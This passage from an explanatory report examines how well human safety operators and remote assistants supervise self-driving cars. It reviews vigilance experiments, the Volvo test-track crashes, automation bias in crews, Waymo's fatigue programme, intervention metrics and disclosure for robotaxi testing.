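Airport security offers a model for testing attention on the job. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and screeners learn immediately whether they missed it. This measures the miss rate and may also lower it, because targets appear more often and screeners get the kind of feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments.

At the third stage in the table, the car has one real failure in 100 hours, and operators miss 80 per cent of failures. Suppose the company adds one seeded failure an hour, and operators then watch as carefully as they did when the car really failed once an hour. Their miss rate would return to 5 per cent, and uncaught real failures would drop from one in 125 hours to one in 2,000. This best case requires that operators cannot tell seeded failures from real ones, and that real failures are similar enough to the seeded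 ones for the same habits to catch them. A learning system's newest failures are the least likely to be that similar.

Seeding is also much harder in a car. A false image on an X-ray screen endangers nobody, but making a car drift towards a cyclist puts the cyclist at risk, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium rules out fault injection on public roads. A company could put a false reading on the operator's display without changing how the car drives, but the operator might then learn to watch the display instead of the road.

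Practice with frequent failures may help operators detect rare ones later. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals had become rare for both. An hour of frequent failures in a simulator before each shift might therefore improve operators' attention on the road. Those studies measured performance in later test sessions, not over weeks of uneventful driving, so a company would have to check how long the benefit lasts.

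In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described in the 2025 review, people reported more real signals when signals were common, but also more false ones. A driver who expects a failure every hour will probably brake unnecessarily more often, which is dangerous when traffic is close behind.

### Letting the machine back up the driver

Since people drive better than they supervise, a designer could instead have the person drive and the machine watch for lapses. In four of the other groups in the Delft study, the automation took control only when an eye tracker indicated that the driver was distracted. For two of these groups, the car also had to be about to leave the road or hit something. A seventh group drove with no automation. The numbers below exclude two participants.

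| Arrangement | Time classed as distracted | Outcome at the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, person's hands off the wheel | 76% | No response to 12 of 26 |
| Machine drives, one hand on the wheel | 74% | No response to 4 of 26 |
| Person drives, machine is the backup | 54% | 45 collisions in 102 encounters |
| Person drives, no automation | 53% | No collisions in 24 encounters |

Cabrall and colleagues instead emphasise that supervisors failed to respond to 31 per cent of the obstacles, whereas drivers with a machine as backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3 per cent. These figures measure slightly different things. The researchers checked the records for steering or braking by the supervisors, but for drivers with a backup they counted the collisions in which an experimenter had judged that the person was not trying to avoid the obstacle.

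The collisions make the arrangement look much less safe. Cabrall and colleagues explain 37 of the 45 as artefacts of their prototype. In 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. In the other 18, the system had misapplied its own rules about who should be in control. A better prototype might eliminate those 18, but the 19 are harder to dismiss, because the idea itself carries the risk that a backup takes control at the wrong moment and does not return it.

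The results for attention are more encouraging. Drivers with a machine backup were distracted about as much of the time as drivers without one, and much less of the time than supervisors. Drivers with the backup did not seem to rely on it, whether or not the display showed that it was there. But each drive lasted less than three minutes, so the results cannot show whether people would start to rely on the backup after weeks of use.

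Triggering the backup on the eyes alone also made it intrusive. It controlled the car for 56 per cent of the drive, compared with 17 per cent when it also required a predicted collision or departure from the road. Among people who could see when the backup was active, those with the less intrusive version were more satisfied with it.

Role reversal has a more basic drawback for an exploratory deployment, because developers cannot find all of a learning system's driving faults while a human is driving. They can safely find many early errors by running the software in the background and comparing its decisions with the human driver's. But the comparison does not show how other road users would react to the software's driving, or where a series of small mistakes would have taken the car.

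Partly reversing the roles of human and machine keeps most of the benefit of a full reversal. The learning system drives and the operator watches, while a separate, conventional system brakes in an emergency. Uber adopted this arrangement after the Tempe crash by leaving Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The conventional system's miss rate does not depend on how long the car has gone without a failure, as a person's does.

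### Measuring the miss rate against the failure rate

Much of the dispute about human watchers would end if someone measured how often trained operators miss failures at different failure rates. So far, experiments have mostly used students or other volunteers, sessions of two hours or less, and failures that occur many times an hour. Casner and Schooler tested professionals, but on routine callouts.

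A suitable experiment would randomly assign professional test drivers to cars that fail once an hour, once in 10 hours or once in 100 hours. The drivers would work full shifts on a closed course or in a good simulator, with no other task. One hundred independent failures at each rate would be enough to estimate the share that drivers miss to within about 10 percentage points. That would take 100 hours at the highest failure rate, 1,000 at the middle rate and 10,000 at the lowest. Fifty drivers could complete the 10,000 hours in 25 eight-hour shifts each, which is expensive but well within the means of a large robotaxi company.

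Operators in the first group would see far more failures than the others and would improve with practice. This improvement should count as part of the result, because operators of an unreliable car get the same practice on the road.

The most important factor is how fast the miss rate rises as failures become rarer. If it rises more slowly than failures fall, a careful company could meet Koopman and Osyk's conditions. If it rises faster, the company needs another safeguard in place before it releases the better software. Repeating the experiment with half-hour swaps, cameras or simulator practice before each shift would show how much each remedy slows that rise.

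## Whether watching is enough without understanding the system

A driver can look straight at an obstacle and still not brake, because they expect the car to do it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments on a Swedish test track in which Volvo Cars researchers saw this repeatedly. A camera that tracks only gaze direction would have rated nearly all the drivers as attentive in the last two seconds before the obstacle, including those who hit it.

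### The Volvo experiments

The 106 participants worked for Volvo, but not as test drivers or on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of an SUV that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes, almost always without a fault. Then they came to an obstacle in their lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. They could see it briefly from a bend 11 to 14 seconds away (published accounts differ) before the car in front hid it again. That car swerved around the obstacle about three seconds before the SUV would reach it.

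The researchers gave 30 of the participants only short instructions to supervise the car, asked them to keep their hands off the wheel, and gave them no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because this car braked by itself, but only one driver began to steer before it braked.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told them that the car had limitations and that they must step in whenever necessary. Sixty had also received half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. All 76 got a message on the instrument panel if they looked away for too long, and 30 also got reminders to hold the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 per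 cent) hit the obstacle.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

The reminders improved attention. Shortly before the obstacle, drivers who got them had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those who did not. But crash rates did not differ significantly between the five groups, although the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate benefit from training.

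Nobody in these experiments drove by hand, so the experiments cannot show how many of the crashes were due to automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared driving by hand with supervising the car, using other hazards. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later when supervising than when driving, and came closer to a collision.

### Why drivers who saw the obstacle did not act

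Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. To avoid the obstacle, a driver had to see it and predict that the car would not handle it. Half an hour of smooth driving had led many of them to expect that it would, despite the training. One driver who crashed recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8.

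*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the videos of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Both groups typically showed the first sign of surprise about seven and a half seconds before the obstacle, but the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered.

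At 70 kilometres an hour, a driver has little time to wait. The car in front pulled away when the obstacle was about 60 metres ahead, and hard braking from that speed takes roughly 21 metres. That leaves 39 metres, or about two seconds, in which to begin braking. A driver who takes one second to find out whether the car will brake has used half of that time. Steering around the obstacle can start a little later, and most of the drivers who avoided it did so by steering.

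Holding the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 equally trained drivers who did not have to. The Delft simulator study described earlier found a large benefit from keeping one hand on the wheel, but its participants had a distracting task and met their first obstacle after about a minute. Holding the wheel may help distracted drivers more than those who are watching and waiting for the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues think it could also help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way.

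The expectation account calls for some caution. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Some also said that a collision in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the bag, so they probably did not simply decide that a bag was safe to drive over, but both objects were soft.

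Attention mattered as well. Among the 60 trained drivers, 38 per cent of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the whole drive of 54 participants and found three warning signs: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to the reminders, and keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the road ahead. An ordinary attention monitor would count that last pattern as good behaviour. An algorithm that combined all three signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. If it works equally well on new drivers, a company could use it to relieve an operator before a failure occurs.

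### What training about limits can change

Unlike the Volvo researchers, who told everyone the truth about the car, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) deliberately misled half of their 96 participants in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They set up one car to steer in two ways. The better version stayed in the middle of the lane and took most curves, while the worse one wandered between the lane markings and could not take curves without help. In training, the researchers told half of the drivers of each version that they would seldom need to intervene, and the other half that they probably would.

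During a 45-minute drive on public roads, the odds of drivers having their hands off the wheel most of the time were about three times as high after the optimistic training (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). How well the car steered had no significant effect. On a test track afterwards, drivers with both the optimistic training and the better car spent the most time looking away from the road.

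Midway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden by another car. Training made no significant difference to how quickly drivers resolved the situation, and in 13 cases an experimenter intervened because the driver had not reacted within six seconds. Several drivers who met the slow vehicle were watching it but did not brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". This was partly reasonable, because the car's cruise control could slow it down. But a driver who is waiting to see whether the car will brake looks the same to an observer whether or not it is going to.

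The two studies suggest that exaggerating a car's abilities makes drivers less ready to take over, but that describing its limits accurately does not make them ready enough. Drivers were warned that the car might not detect some obstacles, but half an hour without such a mistake may have weakened the warning's effect.

A clear signal from the car can get drivers to take over in time, since they no longer have to predict when they will need to. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a test-track experiment in which the car issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took control and none collided. The comparison with the Volvo experiments described above is loose because the hazard was different. A car can also only warn drivers about problems it detects.

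### When an update changes the machine

An operator who has learned exactly where a system fails has to learn this again when the developer changes the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with an online game. An AI adviser called Marvin labels each of a series of objects as defective or not. A player who accepts the advice earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The player can instead have the correct answer computed, which earns and costs nothing.

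Marvin is initially right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything earns nothing on average:

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0

Players made money only by learning which objects their adviser, Marvin, got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, all the remaining errors were of a kind they already knew, and their results improved. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had got right before. Until they learned the new pattern, these players did worse than players whose adviser had never been updated.

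The payments show why. Take a player who knows the old version perfectly and sees 100 objects. They accept Marvin's advice on the 80 it gets right and earn 320 cents. The new version makes only 15 errors, but suppose that 10 of them fall among the 80 objects the player trusts. The player now earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, although the adviser has become more accurate. (The split of the errors is invented.)

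Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the score is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. They also calculated the score for programs that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, training each program on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The retrained programs were always better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. Few developers increase their data 25-fold in one step, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive.

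A developer can reduce the number of new errors by penalising them during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible with the old one. Up to a point, increasing λ reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could require a noticeably worse program.

Later work suggests that people do not reliably correct their expectations on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarizes studies in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and in which a simple notice of an update helped restore trust after failures. Restored trust does not necessarily help a backup operator, because the notice does not identify the new errors. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update can improve a system overall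 and still hurt the performance of individual users. In a test fleet, an operator who mostly drives at night could be worse off after an update that helps everyone else. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a user who has seen a system do well at one task may also expect more of it at another.

Test drivers have a harder time learning how their system fails than Bansal's players did. The players learned the result of every decision and saw one of Marvin's errors about every seven rounds. Suppose a car fails on average once in 100 hours of driving and gets an update every week. An operator who drives it 40 hours a week will see no failures from about two-thirds of versions, and so will have almost no evidence of how each version fails.

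The developer is in a better position because it can run the old and new software on the same recorded drives, calculate a compatibility score and list the situations that the old version handled and the new one does not. That list would be more useful in a morning briefing than a description of which software modules changed, though it would still omit failures that appear in none of the recordings.

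### When stepping in makes things worse

Misunderstanding a system can also lead an operator to act when they should not, or to do the wrong thing. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, described earlier, took over from the automation, but one of them then stalled the aircraft. Measuring takeover time would have captured the response, but not the fact that it turned an instrument fault into a fatal emergency.

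Somebody had to fly in that case because the automation had stopped flying the plane. A test driver, however, often takes control while the car is still driving itself. In 2018, a Waymo test car collided with a motorcyclist after its test driver had taken control. Such a takeover makes things worse only if the car would have avoided the collision by itself. A company can check this by rerunning its software on the recorded data, but it is then assessing its own product.

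Drivers sometimes take over by accident. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, drivers said they had unintentionally switched the automation off by turning the wheel slightly too hard, in one case while trying to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel. A driver who does not notice may think the car is still steering when nobody is.

Whether an operator improves safety therefore depends on the failures they catch and on the dangers they create:

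net benefit per hour = failures × share caught − needless takeovers × share that cause danger

Suppose a car fails dangerously once in 100 hours and its operator catches 60 per cent of the failures. The operator prevents 0.006 dangerous events an hour. They also take over needlessly twice an hour, and one in 1,000 of these takeovers puts somebody in danger, which adds 0.002 events. The operator is clearly worth having. If the car improves until it fails once in 1,000 hours and nothing else changes, the operator prevents only 0.0006 events an hour and still causes 0.002. The car would then be safer alone. (All these figures are invented, and they treat every dangerous event as equally serious.)

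An update can lead operators to take over unnecessarily even when it introduces no new errors. An operator who has learned that the car misjudges a certain junction will keep taking over there after the developer has fixed the fault. Each takeover carries a small risk and prevents the operator from finding out that the car can now handle the junction.

### Whether professional operators are different

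The results of the Volvo experiments may not apply to professional test operators. The drivers were amateurs who had known the car for half an hour and had no particular reason to think it would fail. A test operator is there because the developer expects failures, and the operator has seen some of them and can practise responding.

The low-trust drivers give this reply some support. If a company could get its operators to distrust the car as much as those 26 people did, it might avoid most of the crashes. But 26 drivers without a crash are too few to show that such operators are reliable, because the true miss rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. It is also unclear whether anyone can stay that distrustful through weeks in which the car does nothing wrong.

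Experiencing a failure has mixed effects. For 16 of the Volvo drivers, the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six did not correct the drift, and five of the 16 went on to hit the bag. Apparently, one fault did not make all of them expect a different kind of fault. In the Virginia experiment, drivers looked at the road more and kept their hands on the wheel more often after the surprise, but their stated trust in the steering did not fall significantly. These effects lasted for the rest of a single session, so they are weak evidence of how an operator would behave a month after the last real failure.

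Professionals can also follow a rule that ordinary drivers do not have. A company might tell its operators to brake if the car has not begun to slow by a certain distance from an obstacle, so they need not guess what it will do. This seems to be the most promising difference between the two groups, because it addresses the waiting that Pipkorn and colleagues measured. However, the rule leads to more needless takeovers, and it works only when the operator recognises the hazard.

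A direct test would put professional operators and ordinary drivers in the same car on the same track. Both groups would spend several shifts with one version of the software and learn its known faults. The developer would then install an update that fixes some faults and introduces a new one. The developer would tell a random half of each group only that the software had changed, and give the other half a list of changed behaviours that covered the kind of situation where the new fault occurs. Hours later, without warning, the car would fail to respond to a soft obstacle.

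The researchers should ask drivers during ordinary breaks, before a crash could influence their answers, which of several filmed situations they think the car can handle. The drive should also include obstacles that the car avoids, so that drivers who grab the wheel at every obstacle don't appear to perform perfectly.

If 28 per cent of ordinary drivers crashed, as they did at Volvo, and 10 per cent of professionals did, the researchers would need about 70 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the effect of the list among professionals alone would probably take more people, because fewer of them would crash. Each person could be surprised this way only once, because afterwards they would expect it to happen again.

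## Staffing, supervision and pressure not to intervene

A company that runs test cars chooses its operators, trains them, sets their hours and decides how to treat those who intervene often. These choices could make professional operators much better at catching failures than the volunteers in most experiments. Engineering bodies have published guidance on many of these choices, but few of their recommendations are based on measurements of how many failures operators miss.

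### What the guidance asks for

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), usually called J3018, covers road tests of prototypes at automation Levels 3 to 5. It deals with training, workload, route choice, pre-trip checks, monitoring, debriefing and incidents, but only for test drivers inside the vehicle. *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884, 2021), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, also covers operators who stand outside the vehicle and keep it in sight.

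Much of the practical guidance on staffing comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), whose recommendations SAE International incorporated into J3018 in 2020. Candidates should have at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violation in the last three years, and should pass a drug test and a criminal background check. They train first in a classroom and on a closed course, then go onto public roads with an experienced colleague supervising once they have passed written and practical tests. While the car is moving, they may not use personal devices, eat or wear headphones. The company should monitor their attention and, if the monitoring system gives no live warnings, review the recordings periodically.

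The support for these requirements varies a good deal.

| Requirement | Evidence that it helps operators catch failures |
|---|---|
| Clean driving record, drug test | Plausible, but the AVSC cites no test of the effect |
| No personal devices | Strong: handheld devices slow takeovers in experiments |
| A 15-minute break every two hours | Laboratory studies support breaks, but mostly more frequent ones |
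| A limit on daily hours | Taken from other jobs |
| Attention monitoring | Detects drivers who look away, but not those who watch and wait for the car to act |
| Two people on board in early tests | Experiments with crews found no fall in missed events |

The AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers. It cites federal limits of eight or nine hours' flying for pilots, 11 hours' driving for lorry drivers carrying cargo and 12 hours for train crews. But lorry drivers steer the whole time, so the 11-hour limit is weak evidence of how long someone can monitor an automated vehicle.

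The recommendation to use two people applies to early-stage testing, when failures are frequent and easier to watch for. But the AVSC warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. A company that removes the second person as its software improves, without adding another safeguard, reduces supervision as watching gets harder.

Since July 2026, test drivers have been able to earn a skill certificate from SAE International by taking an examination. The certificate can help a company choose its drivers, but the examination does not measure how well someone stays attentive in the sixth hour of a shift.

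### Waymo's fatigue programme

In 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, it let employees from outside the project supervise an early system on motorways. These employees had two hours of training and knew that the company was monitoring them. Some used their devices extensively, some fell asleep, and by the end every participant had clearly been inattentive at times. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reports that 66 per cent of sessions longer than 30 minutes contained incautious behaviour, compared with 11 per cent of sessions shorter than 15 minutes.

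Part of this difference arises because a longer session leaves more time for a lapse. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the risk per minute stayed constant, the long ones would have needed to last about an hour and a half to reach 66 per cent. If they were shorter than that, the risk per minute rose as a session went on. These drivers were not trained test operators, but the result is a reason to doubt that a break every two hours is enough.

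The programme Waymo now recommends has 20 countermeasures. Operators rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they begin or resume supervising the car. A rating of 6 or more prompts them to consider an extra break, after which they rate themselves again. Employers are not supposed to use these ratings to judge performance, because operators would then have a reason to exaggerate their alertness.

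In the car, a camera tracks the operator's eyes and head. If it detects fatigue, the system can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It can also send the video to several remote raters, who independently rate the operator's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or longer is a sign of being very drowsy. Raters also check operators whom the camera has not flagged, and they do not know which videos were flagged, so the camera's results cannot influence their ratings.

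The car can also send the operator a question about driving conditions, which the operator answers with a button on the steering wheel. If the operator doesn't answer, the car sends another, and after a second miss support staff can call. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people with a second task neglected their gauges. Waymo addresses this by asking only when the operator has had little else to do, and by letting operators ignore any question. Favaro and colleagues note that such tasks improve alertness only briefly.

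Another measure deals with accidental takeovers. An operator who taps the accelerator when the car hits a pothole may switch off the automation without noticing, so the car gives an alert at once, and another if the operator still seems not to have taken control.

The programme is more thorough than the AVSC's guidance, but its effect on missed failures is unknown. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to validate the measures for people who supervise automation. They mostly describe what employers "may" or "should" do, because Waymo's operators work for contractors, who decide on shifts and discipline. The programme mainly addresses sleepiness and monotony, not deliberate phone use.

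### Whether a second person helps

Adding a second watcher ought to reduce misses sharply. If each of two people misses 20 per cent of failures, and their lapses are independent, the share that both miss is:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether crews achieve anything like this. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments with students on a simple flight simulation. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. An automated aid alerted them when something needed a response, but it missed some events and gave some wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

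The first experiment measured the effect of the aid on 80 people working alone. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Overall, people with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it. People who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events.

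The second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 crews of two. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 per cent, and the crews did no better than the individuals. Two independent watchers who each missed 31 per cent would together miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 of the six events. An improvement that large would have been hard to overlook with this many participants, but a small one could have gone undetected. The journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports that crews were also just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction.

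The second crew member in the experiment had 75 multiplication problems to work through as well as the instruments to watch, so the crews did not have two full-time watchers. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison with a test car in which the second person logs events on a laptop, but a weaker one with a car in which both people watch the road. NASA also ran a related study with pilots in pairs, who made these errors too, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

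One possible reason is that people try less hard in a group. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. Reduced effort alone is not enough to explain the result. If working in a pair doubled each person's miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent, two independent watchers would still both miss only 4 per cent of flashes.

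The benefit disappears if both people miss the same failures. After hours of faultless driving, both may have relaxed and may expect the car to brake for the obstacle ahead. If each misses 20 failures in 100, and 18 of these are the same, the pair still misses 18 per cent. The company then pays a second salary to lower the miss rate by two percentage points.

Waymo found further problems when it asked its own operators about working in pairs. The second person sits beside the driver, facing forward, and cannot see the driver's face properly. Operators took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, were reluctant to report a colleague they liked, and timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. They also tended to assume all was well until the colleague pointed out signs of fatigue. Waymo therefore lets qualified operators work alone on some versions of its software. This saves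 the company money, and its evidence comes from interviews and observations without numbers, but the findings fit the laboratory results.

Even if a second person doesn't improve detection, their presence may deter deliberate misconduct, as two of Uber's former operators suggested. The second person can also take over the logging so that the driver only has to watch the road, and the two can swap seats every half hour. A company that wants these benefits should organise the work around them instead of counting on the second person to improve detection.

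### Holding operators accountable

If people relax because they think the machine or a colleague is responsible, a company might try telling them that they are responsible themselves. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, who flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

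The pattern does not show that feeling accountable prevents errors, because the researchers found it only when they went back through the results, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Airline pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little to their sense of accountability.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their decisions. The aid gave students an answer to check, whereas a test driver's hardest task is to notice a failure when the car gives no warning.

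In Skitka's crew experiment, some participants received training about the two typical errors, failing to notice unannounced events and following wrong instructions. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Ordering participants to verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it, did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

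Warnings and the threat of dismissal are therefore unlikely to reduce the miss rate much. Although neither experiment tested this, holding operators accountable for how they watch, which a supervisor can observe on every shift, may work better than holding them accountable for the outcome of a failure that may happen once a year.

### Safety and test results pull in different directions

An operator who takes over early protects the people nearby but prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done. Suppose a cyclist swerves and the operator brakes three seconds before a possible collision. The car might have braked half a second later or not at all, and the engineers can't directly observe which. They can still learn something from the takeover, including by using it as training data.

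Waiting for that answer uses up the time budget. In the earlier example of a car 50 metres from an obstacle, the driver has about 2.6 seconds to begin braking hard, and an attentive driver needs an estimated 1.8 seconds on average. An average driver instructed to wait one second and see what the car does would therefore brake too late.

The AVSC's guidance makes safe operation the test driver's sole responsibility and recommends that drivers learn to take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition". Uber's rule at the time of the Tempe crash, to step in only when a collision was imminent, was close to the opposite. Uber's self-driving division was among the five member companies that contributed to the guidance the year after the crash.

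A written rule may not count for much if managers, investors or regulators rank developers by how seldom their operators step in. The number of interventions depends on the operator as well as the car:

interventions = failures × (1 − miss rate) + needless takeovers

Suppose a car makes 20 dangerous errors in 10,000 kilometres. Its operators catch 18 of them and also take over 82 times as a precaution. That makes 100 interventions, or one every 100 kilometres. Managers then tell the operators to hold off until they are sure. Precautionary takeovers fall to 34, but the operators now catch only 16 of the errors. The car has gone from one intervention every 100 kilometres to one every 200, which looks like a great improvement in the software. The software is the same, and the number of uncaught errors has doubled from two to four. (These figures are invented.)

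By this measure, an operator who has fallen asleep scores very well until the car crashes. The ranking can lead operators to delay even if nobody orders them to. It is enough that supervisors question every takeover and no one asks about the times an operator should have stepped in but didn't.

Companies have a legitimate reason to discourage some takeovers, since needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. They can review individual takeovers for safety instead of setting a target for the total number. Waymo's reason for keeping sleepiness ratings out of performance reviews also applies here, because operators have a reason to wait if a takeover can count against them.

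Engineers can recover much of the lost information by rerunning the software on the recorded data, although the recording cannot show how the cyclist would have reacted. They can then recreate the situation on a closed course, with a dummy in place of the cyclist, and let the failure continue without intervention.

### Tesla's safety monitors

The same tension can continue once passengers are on board, as in Tesla's robotaxi service. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes the service's launch in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen Model Y cars and a human observer in the front seat of each. In a video from the first day, a car signals left in a turning lane, abandons the turn about halfway through and drives into an oncoming lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety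 regulator, asked Tesla for more information. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, without advance approval from NHTSA, which investigates possible defects afterwards.

Techdirt is openly hostile to Tesla, and people are more likely to share a video of a mistake than one of an uneventful ride, so the videos don't show how often the cars failed. They do show that a car could enter the wrong lane with an observer on board. The observer may have been slow to react, seen that the lane was empty, or had no quick way to correct the steering.

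The last possibility depends on the monitor's seat and controls. A monitor behind the wheel can steer and brake immediately, but one in the passenger seat of an ordinary car has to rely on whatever stop control the company provides. Suppose that control slows a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour at 3 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. The car then needs about 32 metres to stop, compared with about 14 under hard braking. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the gentler stop cuts the monitor's time to react from about 2.6 seconds to 1.3, which is less than an attentive driver needs on average. A monitor with only such a control could stop a car that is behaving oddly, but could rarely prevent a sudden collision.

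Crash reports from a service like this reflect the combined performance of the car and the monitor. A low crash rate may mean that the car drives well or that the monitor keeps preventing crashes, and a crash doesn't show how many earlier failures the monitor caught. To separate the car's performance from the monitor's, an outsider would need to know the distance driven with a monitor on board, the number of times monitors intervened, and how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

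### What outsiders would need to know

The AVSC suggests that US states with concerns about test drivers ask companies for a summary of their training. That is a reasonable start, but training is only part of a programme, and Uber's operator in Tempe had completed her training.

A developer could easily disclose its operators' working conditions, most usefully the length of shifts, the longest time an operator watches without a break, and any other duties during that time. Eight-hour shifts with half-hour turns at the wheel may demand less of operators than four-hour shifts with a single break.

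Pay and promotion criteria matter as much, for managers as well as operators. If a contractor earns more for each kilometre without an interruption, its supervisors have a reason to discourage takeovers even when the developer's official policy encourages them. The developer should therefore publish the relevant contract terms along with its exact instructions on when to intervene. It should also report how many takeovers it later judged necessary, and how it decided.

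The most informative disclosure would be the miss rate on seeded failures from closed-course tests, along with the number of trials. If operators missed 3 of 50 seeded failures, the measured rate is 6 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. The company should also report how long operators had been watching before each failure and whether they knew a test was coming, because a low miss rate in the first ten minutes of an announced test is weak evidence of how they perform on an ordinary afternoon.

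Outside auditors could check these disclosures. In December 2021, the AVSC announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a self-driving car developer, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An audit of procedures can show whether a company reviews cabin video as often as it claims. To judge whether operators are catching failures, the auditor would also have to randomly sample drives, look for the car's errors in the recorded data, and check how the operator responded to each.

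## Remote operators who help when the machine asks

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to take over. When its software cannot determine what to do, it sends a request for help to a remote assistant who is on call for the whole fleet. This spares the assistant from having to monitor long, uneventful drives, which people do badly. Safety depends on whether the car requests help in time and whether the assistant answers correctly and soon enough.

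### From question to answer

In early 2026, seven American developers described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who had opened an inquiry into it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks ask for advice in situations such as an unusual road closure, and that a truck would pull off the road safely if nobody replied. Waymo's letter describes each step in more detail.

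A Waymo car may send a question to a remote agent even when its software could confidently proceed. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before an agent replies. Otherwise, the company's system matches the request with an available agent who is certified for that kind of task. Requests can be as simple as checking whether the car is clean, but some require the agent to provide a path around an obstacle.

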